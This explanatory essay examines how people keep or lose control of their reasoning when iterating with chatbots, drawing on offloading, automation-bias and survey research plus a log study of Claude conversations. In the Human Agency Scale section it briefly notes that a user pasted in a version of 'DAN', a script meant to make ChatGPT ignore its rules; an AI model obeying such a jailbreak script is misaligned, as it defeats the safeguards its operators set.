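# Whether people keep control of their reasoning when they work back and forth with a chatbot

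## What it means to keep control of reasoning in a conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to generate more. People use them to write letters, debug code, revise for exams and think through decisions. They often ask, read the reply and ask again several times before taking away a result. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists now study how much of the thinking people do themselves in these conversations.

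People keep control of their reasoning in a conversation with a chatbot when they decide what the problem is, what to ask next, whether an answer is good enough and what goes into the finished work. They can do this even if the chatbot does the calculations or drafts the text. A person can also type a lot without making any of these decisions.

### A household budget in five turns

Ana, a hypothetical nurse, takes home $3,000 a month. Last March, her yearly car insurance bill overdrew her account. Now, in December, she explains this to a chatbot and asks for a monthly budget that will get her through next March. The chatbot returns a table based on a common rule of thumb, with half of her income for needs, 30 percent for wants and 20 percent, or $600, for savings. Ana replies that the insurance will cost $720 and that she wants to pay off a credit card before she saves anything. In the next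 table, the chatbot moves the $600 to the card and adds $60 a month for insurance.

That spreads the $720 over twelve months, but Ana notices that the bill is due in three. She writes back that the line has to be $240 until March and that the extra $180 will come out of the card payment. Then, without waiting for another table, she types the budget into her own spreadsheet and cuts the restaurant money too, because she will be working nights in January.

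A turn is one message from either Ana or the chatbot, so this conversation has five turns, three of Ana's and two of the chatbot's. An iteration is a further round of prompt and answer on the same problem. Own input is anything the person adds in a turn that the chatbot did not supply, such as a fact (the $720), a judgement (the card comes before savings), a correction (the $240), a constraint or a reason. Some cases are borderline. "Make it shorter" expresses a preference but adds little, because it could apply to any text, whereas "make it shorter, my landlord only reads the first paragraph" also adds a fact that the chatbot could not have supplied.

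Ana could have kept or lost control at four points. She framed the problem herself, as getting through March. If she had typed only that she wanted a budget for $3,000 a month, the rule of thumb would have reduced the problem to dividing a sum into three shares, and March would have been left out. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes how an AI's restatement of a vague idea can either separate it into its parts or narrow it too early into a clear, fluent frame that omits whatever the person had not yet managed to put into words. The influence may start even earlier. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for people who use AI, attributes much of the effect on users' thinking to how they frame a problem before they consult the chatbot.

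Between answers, Ana steered the conversation by choosing the next question and deciding when to stop. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a guide to patterns of working with AI, advises people to probe the chatbot and reflect on each response to catch where it departs from their own judgement. For exploratory tasks, the guide follows the researcher Dalsgaard, who sees the aim of prompting as learning what the right question is. By that standard, Ana's first table was useful even though she threw most of it away, because the savings line reminded her of the credit card. A chatbot may also end its answer by offering a next step, and a person who always says yes has handed over the steering without deciding to.

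She then checked the insurance line against the date on the bill, a source outside the conversation, and overrode it. Overriding an AI answer means rejecting or changing it instead of accepting it. Keeping the $60 would have been overreliance, which means following AI output when it is wrong. Finally, she built the spreadsheet, which contains the chatbot's categories, her corrections and a cut to the restaurant money that she never mentioned in the chat.

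A coarser description is based on where the person comes in the sequence. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked students and staff at a German university which chain of steps they follow on hard problems, with options such as "Think, Internet, ChatGPT, Further Processing". They describe the person as having one of three roles in these chains: an initiator starts the problem-solving, a processor works on it in the middle, and an integrator puts the final answer together. Ana does all three. The person nearly always types the first message, so to count as an initiator they must also do some thinking before typing it. In the chain "ChatGPT, Internet, Think, Further Processing", the person opens the chat but the chatbot supplies the first idea.

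One option in the same survey was a loop from ChatGPT to reformulation and back. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, an earlier paper on the survey (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025), treats this loop as a closed cycle of refinement with no outside check. Ana's conversation could easily have gone that way. She could have asked for a budget, received a table, asked whether the chatbot could improve it, received another table, said thanks and pasted it into her spreadsheet. That conversation would also have had five turns, with one further iteration and almost no input of her own.

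It is hard to tell who was in charge from the number of turns or the share of the work the chatbot did. Ru separates "execution locus", meaning who carries out a given step, from "cognitive governance", meaning who sets the goal and the criteria, picks the next step, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement. A person can hand over most of the execution and keep the governance. A person can also do a lot of the work by hand while following a framing and standards that came from the AI. Ru offers governance as a working concept and has no measurements of it, but the distinction is hard to do without, because the two cases can look identical from the outside. Two people may each read and submit a text the AI wrote, when one judged it by her own standards and the other by the chatbot's.

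### Offloading and surrender

People handed mental work to tools long before chatbots existed. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines its title term as physical action that changes the mental demands of a task so that it takes less effort. Examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. This definition is broad enough to cover nearly any use of a chatbot.

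Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive offloading more narrowly, as deliberately handing over a limited task while still reasoning about the whole. They contrast it with cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. The narrower definition of offloading is more useful for describing conversations, if only because it gives the two behaviors separate names.

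A calculator leaves more of the reasoning to its user than a chatbot does. Suppose Ana wants to know how much to set aside each month for a $720 bill due in three months. To use a calculator, she has to work out the number of months herself before she can divide by it. If she divides by 12 instead of 3, the mistake is hers, and she can see the number she entered. When she gives the whole question to a chatbot, it answers $60. The chatbot has assumed twelve months, and she will find that assumption only if she looks for it. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, point out that a student can copy a whole mathematics word problem into a chatbot and copy the final answer back within seconds. A student with a calculator still has to turn the word problem into a calculation, which is most of the exercise.

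A person doesn't have to use a chatbot this way. Ana could ask it for 720 divided by 3, as she would use a calculator. But she can also hand over much more. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) contrasts earlier digital tools, which mostly supported narrow, low-level tasks, with generative AI, which also takes on synthesis, reasoning, planning and decisions. A person would use those same activities to stay in charge of the problem as a whole.

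Shaw and Nave, who tested the idea in experiments with a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers, describe offloading and surrender as two routes to a response. Psychologists often distinguish System 1, fast intuition, from System 2, slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI. In offloading, the person thinks, draws on System 3, and thinks again before responding. In surrender, the person has a brief intuition, gets the AI's output, and responds without deliberating. They also allow for mixed routes, in which the person verifies the AI's answer before adopting it or overrides it. One can accept the distinction between these routes without agreeing that an AI is a mental system.

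Surrender describes what a person does with an answer, whereas overreliance also depends on whether the answer was any good. If Ana pastes in a correct table without reading it, she has surrendered even though nothing has gone wrong. Shaw and Nave say surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better than the person may be the best policy. They worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Surrender is also hard to observe because people scrutinize answers mostly in their heads, so someone who sees Ana accept a correct answer cannot tell whether she checked it.

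People have long worried that tools for thinking would weaken the mind, and some of those worries now seem misplaced. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that Plato condemned writing on much the same grounds, yet few people now think literacy diminished the human mind. The paper treats whether generative AI is different as an open empirical question. It might be, because older tools such as the calculator left the person to set up the problem.

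### Automation bias and the irony of automation

Well before chatbots, researchers were studying part of this problem as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error, which it traces to work by Mosier and colleagues. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when the table has no line for the dentist and Ana does not think of the dentist. In a commission error, they give up a correct judgement because the machine gives them a wrong cue, as when Ana has $240 in mind, sees $60 and decides she must have been confused. The safety report suggests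 that people follow bad advice because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A pilot usually has some reading of the situation before the alarm sounds, but a person who asks the chatbot first may have no judgement of her own to abandon. Shaw and Nave associate automation bias with specific errors, and surrender with a broader disposition to depend on the machine for what one believes.

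The irony of automation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial process plants and flight decks where designers automated control and left the operator to monitor the system and step in when something failed. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. The operator has to take over when conditions are unusual and call for more skill than normal, yet skills and the ability to recall how the process works both deteriorate without use. Monitoring is no easier, because the company installed the automatic system to do the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". She noted a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators,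 which later generations could not be expected to have. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Only some of this applies to a chatbot. Some of Bainbridge's operators had seconds to act and watched displays on which almost nothing happened, whereas Ana can leave her budget until Sunday. The argument about unused skill applies better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends it to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves between human turns. The paper argues that long use of AI wears down the abilities people need for oversight, which means monitoring and checking AI output and being able to correct or reject it. An agent also gives the person fewer turns in which to notice anything. If Ana's chatbot could set up the bank transfers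 itself, she might not notice the twelve-month mistake until March.

### Directing, checking and doing it alone

Whether a person keeps control of their reasoning in a conversation with a chatbot can mean whether they direct the work, whether they check it, or whether they could do it alone. Words like "reliance" and "dependence" don't distinguish between these questions, though the answers often differ for the same person.

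Ana's answer to all of these questions is yes for the budget. The same week, she uses the chatbot to write to a pension office in Poland on behalf of her grandmother. She directs the letter closely, deciding what to ask for, which documents to mention and how firm to be. But she barely reads Polish, so she can't check the letter or write it herself. At work she lets the chatbot answer a routine email about shift swaps and sends the reply unread. She neither directs nor checks it, though she could easily have written it herself. She checks her running plan carefully but doesn't direct it. She accepts the chatbot's schedule, including its goals, and compares each week's distance with a running club's guide.

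The questions are loosely related. If Bainbridge is right, a person who can no longer do a task will eventually check it badly. But checking is often easier than doing. Ana can confirm the date of a bill without knowing how to draw up a budget, and a friend who reads Polish could look over the letter. Bainbridge thought that an operator who cannot follow a computer's calculations might still judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions are acceptable. That judgement needs some knowledge of the field, though perhaps less than doing the whole job.

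How much each answer matters also depends on the chatbot. As it gets more reliable, there are fewer mistakes for checking to catch, and those that remain may be harder to spot. Directing doesn't lose its value in the same way. However accurate the chatbot became, Ana would still have had to tell it that she wanted to pay off the card before she saved.

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. A conversation log shows a good deal about directing, because the person's turns contain goals, constraints and corrections. It shows only some of the checking. Ana's correction is in the log, but if the insurance line had been right, she would have checked the bill and typed nothing, leaving no trace of the check. To see whether people check, researchers need to use answers they know to be wrong and observe who accepts them. Neither method shows what someone could do without the chatbot, so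 researchers also have to measure unassisted performance, meaning how well the person does a similar task alone.

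## Who starts, who works on the problem and who puts the answer together

Hümmer and colleagues, who supplied the roles of initiator, processor and integrator, gave people at a German university the same questionnaire three times in 2025, asking where they use a chatbot in their problem-solving. By the third round, the most common answer was that they think first, then search the internet, ask ChatGPT and process the result further. The study is small, though, and some of its figures look different once one works out how many people they represent.

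### One questionnaire, three rounds

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025) set out to compare students and staff at the European Campus Rottal-Inn, part of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, with outside professionals. They recruited through LinkedIn, email and lectures, and added the institute's Facebook page for the third wave. The first wave ran from January 29 to February 19, 2025, the second from April 4 to 16 and the third from June 25 to July 9. The team calls this six months, though it is a little over five from the first day to the last.

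The first wave had 21 respondents, the second 36 and the third 23. Huemmer and colleagues (the same lead author, whose name the papers spell both ways) describe the first group as diverse and highly educated. The online survey took 10 to 15 minutes. The respondents were academically affiliated, so the results on problem-solving do not include the comparison with business.

People could join or drop out in any wave. The plan called for statistical models that follow each person over time, but the published results on problem-solving are counts, percentages and averages for whoever answered in each wave. Students made up 43 percent of the first sample and 61 percent of the other two. Women made up a third of the second sample and 61 percent of the third. A shift between waves may therefore mean that people changed their habits or that different people answered.

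The share of respondents who said that using AI for an academic thesis was cheating fell from 66.7 percent in the first wave to 38.9 percent in the second, then rose to 69.6 percent in the third. Hümmer and colleagues suggest a phase of experimentation followed by a return to stricter standards. That is possible, but opinions on cheating don't usually swing by about 30 points and back in five months, and a change in who responded would be a simpler explanation.

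The growth in use is harder to explain by turnover. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent, and by the third wave all 23 respondents used ChatGPT. Asking a chatbot had become ordinary for them, which makes their account of what they do before and after asking more interesting.

### Seven workflows

The researchers asked people how they proceed when solving a difficult or complex problem. Respondents chose from seven fixed workflows or picked "Other". The first column below gives the options as respondents saw them, and the second shows where ChatGPT comes into each one.

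| Workflow | Place of ChatGPT | Wave 1 (21 people) | Wave 2 (35 people) | Wave 3 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, Paper, Sketch, Book, Further Processing | none | 38.1% | 17.1% | 21.7% |
| Think, Internet, Further Processing | none | 9.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Think, ChatGPT, Further Processing | middle | 4.8% | 25.7% | 8.7% |
| Think, Internet, ChatGPT, Further Processing | middle | 14.3% | 25.7% | 39.1% |
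| ChatGPT, Think, Further Processing | first | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| ChatGPT, Internet, Think, Further Processing | first | 0.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| ChatGPT, Reformulation, ChatGPT, Reformulation | throughout | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other | varies | 28.6% | 14.3% | 13.0% |

When a workflow begins with ChatGPT, the person can still be a processor, who thinks in the middle, and an integrator, who does further processing at the end.

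The share of people who describe themselves as starting the problem hardly changed. Together, workflows that begin with "Think" account for 67 percent of answers in the first wave, 74 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third. The next step changed more. In the first wave, ten of 21 people chose a workflow without AI and four put ChatGPT after their own thinking. In the third, those numbers were five and eleven of 23. ChatGPT mostly took the place of books, paper and plain web searches in the middle of the workflow.

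Most of that shift had happened by April. Between the second and third waves, going straight from thinking to ChatGPT became much rarer, while searching the internet in between became more common. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that people who had gone straight to ChatGPT in the second wave later added the search, but these percentages don't show whether any individual did so.

Hümmer and colleagues most stress the rise of "Think, Internet, ChatGPT, Further Processing" from 14.3 percent (three of 21 people) to 39.1 percent (nine of 23). They ran no significance tests because they treat the study as a pilot. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that if nothing had changed, two samples of this size would still differ at least this much about 9 percent of the time. The rise may well be real, since it fits the growth in daily use, but the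 survey alone doesn't establish it.

Together, the two workflows that begin with ChatGPT and then bring in the person's thinking grew from one person (4.8 percent) to four (about 17 percent), which is too few to call a trend. Three of those four people chose the version with an internet search between ChatGPT and their own thinking. Hümmer and colleagues interpret this as getting an orientation from ChatGPT and then validating or expanding it online. Although the search brings in an outside source, a person who starts from ChatGPT's account will probably search for the terms it used, and the results may then confirm details of a framing the person didn't choose.

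The list of options also makes respondents look more involved than they may have been. Six of the seven fixed workflows contain the word "Think" and end in "Further Processing", so almost anyone who picked one was counted as both thinking and finishing the work. "Further Processing" could mean rebuilding a solution from scratch or pasting it into a document. The person does the last step in both cases, but does much integrating only in the first.

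Ana, the nurse with the household budget, would have trouble finding an option on this list that fits what she did. She would probably tick "Think, ChatGPT, Further Processing", and the data would not include the correction that saved her budget.

### The workflow nobody chose

Nobody in any wave chose the workflow "ChatGPT, Reformulation, ChatGPT, Reformulation". Hümmer and colleagues interpret this in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their results, they take it as a good sign that people are not drifting into loops driven purely by AI and that human thinking stays in every major workflow. In their discussion, they take it as a sign that people do not reflect, find errors or improve their work step by step.

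The zero is weak evidence for either. If a share *p* of people like these would choose the loop, the chance that none of the 23 respondents in the third wave would choose it is (1 − *p*) to the power of 23, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 12 percent. So about one person in eight could work this way and the survey could still have missed them. Pooling all 79 answers from the three waves lowers the 12 percent figure to about 4 percent, but some people may have answered more than once. Both calculations also assume a random sample, but this was a convenience sample of whoever responded to the invitations.

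Even a much larger sample would not fix a problem with the wording. The loop is the only option on the list without the word "Think". A person who asks ChatGPT, reads the answer, spots a mistake and rewrites the prompt is thinking each time they rewrite it, so they would have little reason to pick the loop. Someone who sends one prompt after another without much thought might not notice they are doing it, or might not want to say so.

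In the third wave, nobody chose "Think, Internet, Further Processing" either. Yet when the researchers asked respondents to describe in their own words how they tackle a difficult problem, five of the 18 answers went from thinking to the internet with no mention of AI. One of them read "think, internet, own approach". People who had to choose a single workflow evidently left out others they also use, so a zero on this list doesn't show that nobody uses that workflow.

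The same free-text answers contain loops. One respondent described approaching difficult problems as "chatgpt, check via google, maybe reformulate -> chatgpt". Another, writing about complex problems, listed thinking, research, ChatGPT and a check, then a reformulation if necessary, ChatGPT again and another check. Both answers include a check between rounds, and the first names a source outside the chatbot. A third answer, "Think, ChatGPT, Reformulation", mentions no check and is close to the option that nobody chose.

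People in this sample did iterate, and at least some of them checked as they went. The survey didn't collect conversation logs, which would be needed to tell how often they iterated and what they typed.

### Four problems of rising difficulty

The questionnaire also contained the same four mathematical problems in every wave. The first asked for 20 percent of 150. The second involved identifying a right-angled triangle with the Pythagorean theorem. The third asked for a probability over two draws, where the first draw affects the second.

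In the fourth, respondents had to find the most profitable mix of two products, A and B. Total output could not exceed 100 units, and output of B could not exceed output of A by more than 20. Each unit of A earned 20 more than a unit of B. The best plan is therefore to make 100 units of A and none of B, for a profit of 5,000. Many respondents in the third wave answered 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600. They may have read the limit of 20 as a target, or thought a plan should include both products. They would have seen the mistake if they had compared their answer with a plan that used only A.

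For each problem, respondents rated the difficulty and said whether they would ask ChatGPT. They gave an answer, which the researchers marked right or wrong. They also reported whether they had asked ChatGPT, whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. These are the figures for the third wave:

| Problem | Asked ChatGPT | Thought the solution correct | Said they could prove it | Answered correctly |
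|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 4.5% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Triangle | 43.5% | 93.8% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Probability | 59.1% | 88.2% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Production plan | 63.6% | 93.8% | 80.0% | 47.8% |

People asked ChatGPT more as the problems got harder, and their answers got worse. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect, because people would do worse on harder problems with or without it. The change over time is better evidence. The share who asked ChatGPT about the production plan rose from 41.2 percent in the first wave to 63.6 percent in the third, while accuracy fell from 50.0 to 47.8 percent. Accuracy over all four problems was 75.0, 76.1 and 72.3 percent in the three waves.

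Hümmer and colleagues sometimes give the starting point for the production plan as 44.4 percent, which makes the rise look slightly smaller. That figure is the share who said they *would* ask ChatGPT, which rose only to 52.2 percent. The 63.6 percent figure is the share who said they *had* asked it.

Hümmer and colleagues offer several explanations for the flat accuracy. The people in the later samples may have been less able, or the weaker problem-solvers may have been the ones who turned to ChatGPT. Some people may also have used it as a shortcut around their own analysis. The study had no comparison group without ChatGPT, so they can't tell which of these explanations hold. They also don't break accuracy down by workflow, so we can't see whether people who thought first got more answers right. The results come from the versions of ChatGPT available in early and mid-2025. A current chatbot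 would almost certainly solve the production problem if someone pasted in the whole text.

People also answered differently when asked about a particular problem than when asked about their habits. In the third wave, 56.5 percent said they use AI for simple problems, but only one person asked it to calculate 20 percent of 150. Respondents may have had other simple tasks in mind, such as rewording an email. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the workflow answers as a description of what people do on any given day.

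### The two gaps

Hümmer and colleagues turn these figures into two measures. The belief–performance gap is the share of people who think the solution is correct minus the share of answers that are correct. A positive number means overconfidence. For the production plan in the third wave, the gap is 93.8 minus 47.8, or +46.0 percentage points. The proof–belief gap is the share who say they can prove the solution minus the share who think it is correct. A negative number is supposed to mean that people believe answers they know they can't verify. For the same problem, this gap is 80.0 minus 93.8, or −13.8 points.

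Hümmer and colleagues have published figures of +80.8, +46.0 and +34.6 percentage points for the largest gap between belief and performance, which was on the production plan. The +34.6 comes from the second wave, when 81.3 percent thought their solution correct and 46.7 percent were right. The other two come from the third wave and differ because +80.8 is based on an accuracy of 13.0 percent and +46.0 on an accuracy of 47.8 percent. The table of counts shows eleven right answers out of 23, which fits +46.0, whereas an accuracy of 13.0 percent would mean three. They use 47.8 percent in their discussion, but a summary table still gives 13.0 percent and +80.8.

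The two figures for the proof–belief gap don't conflict because they come from different problems in the third wave, −16.8 from the probability problem and −13.8 from the production plan. In their abstract, Hümmer and colleagues put −13.8 next to +34.6 as if both described the same situation, although they come from different waves.

Even the corrected gap of +46.0 compares different groups. With 23 people, 93.8 percent can only mean 15 out of 16, so only 16 people said whether they thought the solution was correct. All 23 gave an answer, and 11 were right. If all 11 right answers came from those 16 people, 69 percent of them were right and the gap was 25 points. If as few as possible came from them, the gap was 69 points. Either way, at least four people thought a wrong solution was correct, so the overconfidence is real, but its size could be anywhere in that range.

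The evidence for the proof–belief gap is weaker. On the triangle problem, 15 of 16 people thought the solution was correct, and 17 of 21 said they could prove it. More people said they could prove it than said they believed it, and the gap of −12.8 percentage points appears only because more people answered the second question. Hümmer and colleagues conclude from such gaps that users are aware they can't verify what they believe, which may be true of some users but isn't supported by these numbers.

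A simpler comparison is more worrying. For the production plan, 80.0 percent said they could prove their solution, but only 47.8 percent had solved it, and nobody can prove that a wrong answer is right. The two percentages again come from somewhat different groups of people, but that alone makes it hard to explain a gap of 32 points. Hümmer and colleagues rightly add that they never tested anyone's ability to check a solution.

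Over the three waves, the share of respondents who thought their solution to the production plan was correct rose from 63.6 to 81.3 to 93.8 percent, while accuracy stayed at or just under 50 percent. If this wasn't only because the respondents changed between waves, experience with ChatGPT made people more confident in their answers without making the answers better.

### Using ChatGPT as the checker

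About 70 percent of respondents in the second and third waves said they use AI to check correctness, up from 52.4 percent in the first. This is the share who ask the AI to do the checking, not the share who check what the AI tells them.

This matters for the role of integrator, because deciding whether an answer is good enough is a large part of putting it together. The survey question covers students who solve a problem themselves and then ask ChatGPT to look for mistakes. It also covers students who have ChatGPT both write and check the solution, and who may then have no standard for judging it apart from ChatGPT's own.

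Other answers also suggest that respondents came to do more of the beginning of their work themselves and hand more of the middle and end to AI. The share using AI to come up with ideas fell from 66.7 to 47.8 percent, and the share using it for formulations fell from 66.7 to 43.5 percent. Use for research rose from 52.4 to 82.6 percent, and use for regular work rose from 19.0 to 65.2 percent.

They also became less confident. Between the first wave and the third, the share who said they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0 to 72.7 percent, the share who said they could check a solution to one fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent, and the share using AI for difficult problems rose from 52.4 to 73.9 percent. Hümmer and colleagues describe this as an erosion of skill. That may be right, but people may also have learned from ChatGPT's mistakes how hard checking is, in which case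 their lower confidence would be an improvement. For the production plan itself, the share who said they could prove their solution rose from 66.7 to 80.0 percent.

### Experiments on who takes the lead

People who think before asking a chatbot may be more careful in general or know more about the subject, in which case they would do better whatever order they worked in. An experiment can test whether the order itself makes a difference by assigning some people to think first and others to ask first.

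Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Over-rely On Help From Artificial Intelligence In Problem-Solving*, compared help that people requested from an AI with help that the AI offered unprompted. When the help was unprompted, people changed more of their answers and got more of them right. They were also more likely to devalue a correct first answer, which Goutier and colleagues count as overreliance.

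Both results can be true at once. Suppose that 100 people answer a question and 50 are right. After the AI steps in, 20 people switch from a wrong answer to the right one, and 5 switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The group now has 65 right answers, but five people have given up a correct judgement of their own, and a score that counts only final answers would not show this. Whether unprompted help is worth having depends on how the two kinds of switch compare and on how serious it is to lose a correct answer. Someone taking a quiz loses a point, but a nurse who drops a correct dose because a program suggested another may harm a patient.

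In this experiment, people already had an answer when the help came, so they were initiators in both conditions. The conditions differed in who decided that the answer needed another look. People who ask for help usually already doubt their answer. When help arrives uninvited, they may take it as a sign that something is wrong, which would explain why people with correct answers gave them up. Goutier and colleagues interviewed participants afterward about what contributed to the overreliance.

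In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel experimentally compared human-led and model-led ways of creating something with a language model. They warn that letting the model lead can bring overreliance and cognitive offloading, but they still suggest that a writing assistant open with a short stage in which it only asks questions, so that the writer has to state the claims, the audience and the constraints. The writer and the model can then share the initiative, with the writer shaping the text and the model giving feedback and further ideas over several rounds.

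Under this arrangement, the chatbot speaks first, but the person still supplies the first idea. Even if Ana had left March out of her first message, the chatbot would have asked what the budget was for, and she would have told it. The survey's workflows can't capture that exchange, because an option that begins with "ChatGPT" could mean that the chatbot opens with either a question or an answer.

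## How much people direct the chatbot in everyday use

The German questionnaire recorded how people say they work with a chatbot, whereas conversation logs record what they typed. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between April 25 and May 9, 2026, and concluded that the person led in 72 percent of them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also classifies conversations on the website. By its count, people collaborate with the chatbot much less often, though much of the difference comes from how the categories are defined.

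### Labelling conversations that the researchers never read

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University wrote questions that Anthropic ran through Clio, its tool for studying how people use Claude without exposing what any one person wrote. For each question, or "facet", a language model reads the transcript and picks an answer from a fixed list, gives a score on a scale or writes a short description. Clio then groups similar conversations into clusters. The researchers received the size of each cluster, a short description and a count of how often its labels occurred together with other labels, but never saw the conversations themselves. They could tell that people rarely left medical guidance entirely to the AI, for example, but couldn't read those conversations to find out why.

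The sample is a random selection of conversations from free and paid consumer accounts. It excludes Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's products for using Claude as an agent. Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which made up less than 5 percent. Because the sample is of conversations rather than people, someone who opens Claude 20 times a day is far more likely to appear in it than someone who opens it once a week. People who choose Claude may also differ from people who choose ChatGPT.

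To develop the labels, the team took ten conversations per facet from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and labelled them by hand. A small Claude model's labels matched theirs 56 percent of the time at first, so they rewrote the questions until all ten matched. Because the same examples guided the rewriting, this perfect score is weak evidence about new conversations. Even on ten fresh examples, a classifier that is right only 74 percent of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 tries. The team then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers spread across the categories. They mostly did, but that doesn't show that the labels were correct. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels against the Claude conversations themselves.

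### The Human Agency Scale

The 72 percent figure is based on the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and other colleagues introduced in 2025 in a study of AI agents and the US workforce. The scale has five levels, and the examples for the first four come from WildChat. The team found no conversation that clearly fitted the fifth level, H5, so the boiler example is hypothetical.

| Level | What the classifier looks for | Example |
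|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | A user asks in one sentence for a story about a battle between two rival pilots, and the chatbot decides the rest |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | A user asks how Ari Aster would film *Das Cabinet des Dr. Caligari* today, then asks for three scenes |
| H3 | The AI and the person are equal partners and do better than either alone | The chatbot suggests which synthesizer is on an old recording, and the user replies that it sounded more like a different one |
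| H4 | The AI requires human input to complete the task | A user pastes in long instructions for how the chatbot should behave, then asks for a guide to finding their true identity |
| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Someone repairing a boiler reports each reading before the chatbot can suggest the next step |

The classifier could place 244,959 of the conversations on this scale. It put 72 percent at H4, 18.2 percent at H1 or H2, and the rest, just under 10 percent, at H3 or H5. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that people mostly direct the AI as a tool and keep ownership of the work.

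H4 is labeled "human leads, AI assists", but its definition requires only that the AI needs human input to finish the task. A person can provide necessary input without leading, as a client does when giving an accountant receipts for an audit. The H4 example has the same problem, because the user supplied a lot of text but may have written only the last line. Most of the instructions they pasted in are a version of "DAN", a script that circulated widely online for getting ChatGPT to ignore its rules.

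People left the work mostly or wholly to the AI in 58.7 percent of conversations about making presentations, 53.3 percent of those about converting documents and 42.9 percent of those about making spreadsheets. They did so in only 4.9 percent of conversations about personal medical guidance and 4.2 percent of those about fixing consumer hardware. Shao and colleagues describe the last two as showing strong human control. But a chatbot can make slides from a topic alone, whereas it can't say much about a rash until someone describes it. Even if that person then does whatever the chatbot recommends, the classifier could reasonably choose H4 because the person supplied necessary input. The figures may therefore be a better measure of how much information each task needs from the person than of who was in charge.

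Even so, the task doesn't fully determine how much control people keep. In nearly every category, conversations are spread across the scale, and about 41 percent of those about presentations were at H3 or above. Shao and colleagues conclude that people decide from one conversation to the next how much control to keep. Classification error probably accounts for some of the spread, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

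### Asking for everything at once

In 41 percent of conversations, the person asked for the whole output in one go, which is the lowest score on a scale from 1 to 6 for how far people break work into steps. The average was 2.46. Requests were also fairly vague. Their most common score for precision was 2, which stands for a general direction with some context. Shao and colleagues infer that most people think of the chatbot as something to delegate to, and that few manage it step by step.

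That can be consistent with the finding that people lead in 72 percent of conversations, because how someone opens a conversation is a poor guide to how they will run it. A person can ask for a complete draft and then criticize it in detail. Ana first asked for a whole budget, then added the most important facts once she had a table to disagree with.

People put in more effort when more was at stake. To measure stakes, the classifier considered how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake would do. It then sorted tasks into four tiers:

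- *Ephemeral* tasks are private and easy to undo, such as personal notes.
- *Operational* tasks affect a team, such as an internal document.
- *Consequential* tasks reach outsiders or are hard to undo, such as a delicate email to a client.
- *High-stakes* tasks are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal effects, such as a regulatory filing.

About a third of conversations involved no task that the classifier could rate. Among the rest, 44 percent were consequential and 12 percent high-stakes. Together these make up a majority of rated conversations, as Shao and colleagues stress, but only about 37 percent of all conversations. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest for stakes. Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked second from the bottom, presumably because the advice is private and usually affects only the user. That ranking may understate the stakes of some health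 questions, such as those about the dose of a medicine.

Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, nearly twice the 6.5 for ephemeral tasks. People also worded their requests more precisely at each higher tier. They broke the work into more steps up to the consequential tier, but into slightly fewer for high-stakes tasks than for consequential ones.

### What people do with the answer

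The classifier also chose one label for what the person mainly did with the output: use it verbatim, ask questions to understand it, adapt it, critique it and ask for specific changes, or reject it. Verbatim use fell from 21 percent on ephemeral tasks to 13 percent on high-stakes ones. Adapting rose from 46 percent on ephemeral tasks to 49 percent on operational and 60 percent on consequential ones, then dropped to 52 percent on high-stakes tasks. From consequential to high-stakes tasks, the share of people who mainly asked questions rose from 11 to 21 percent.

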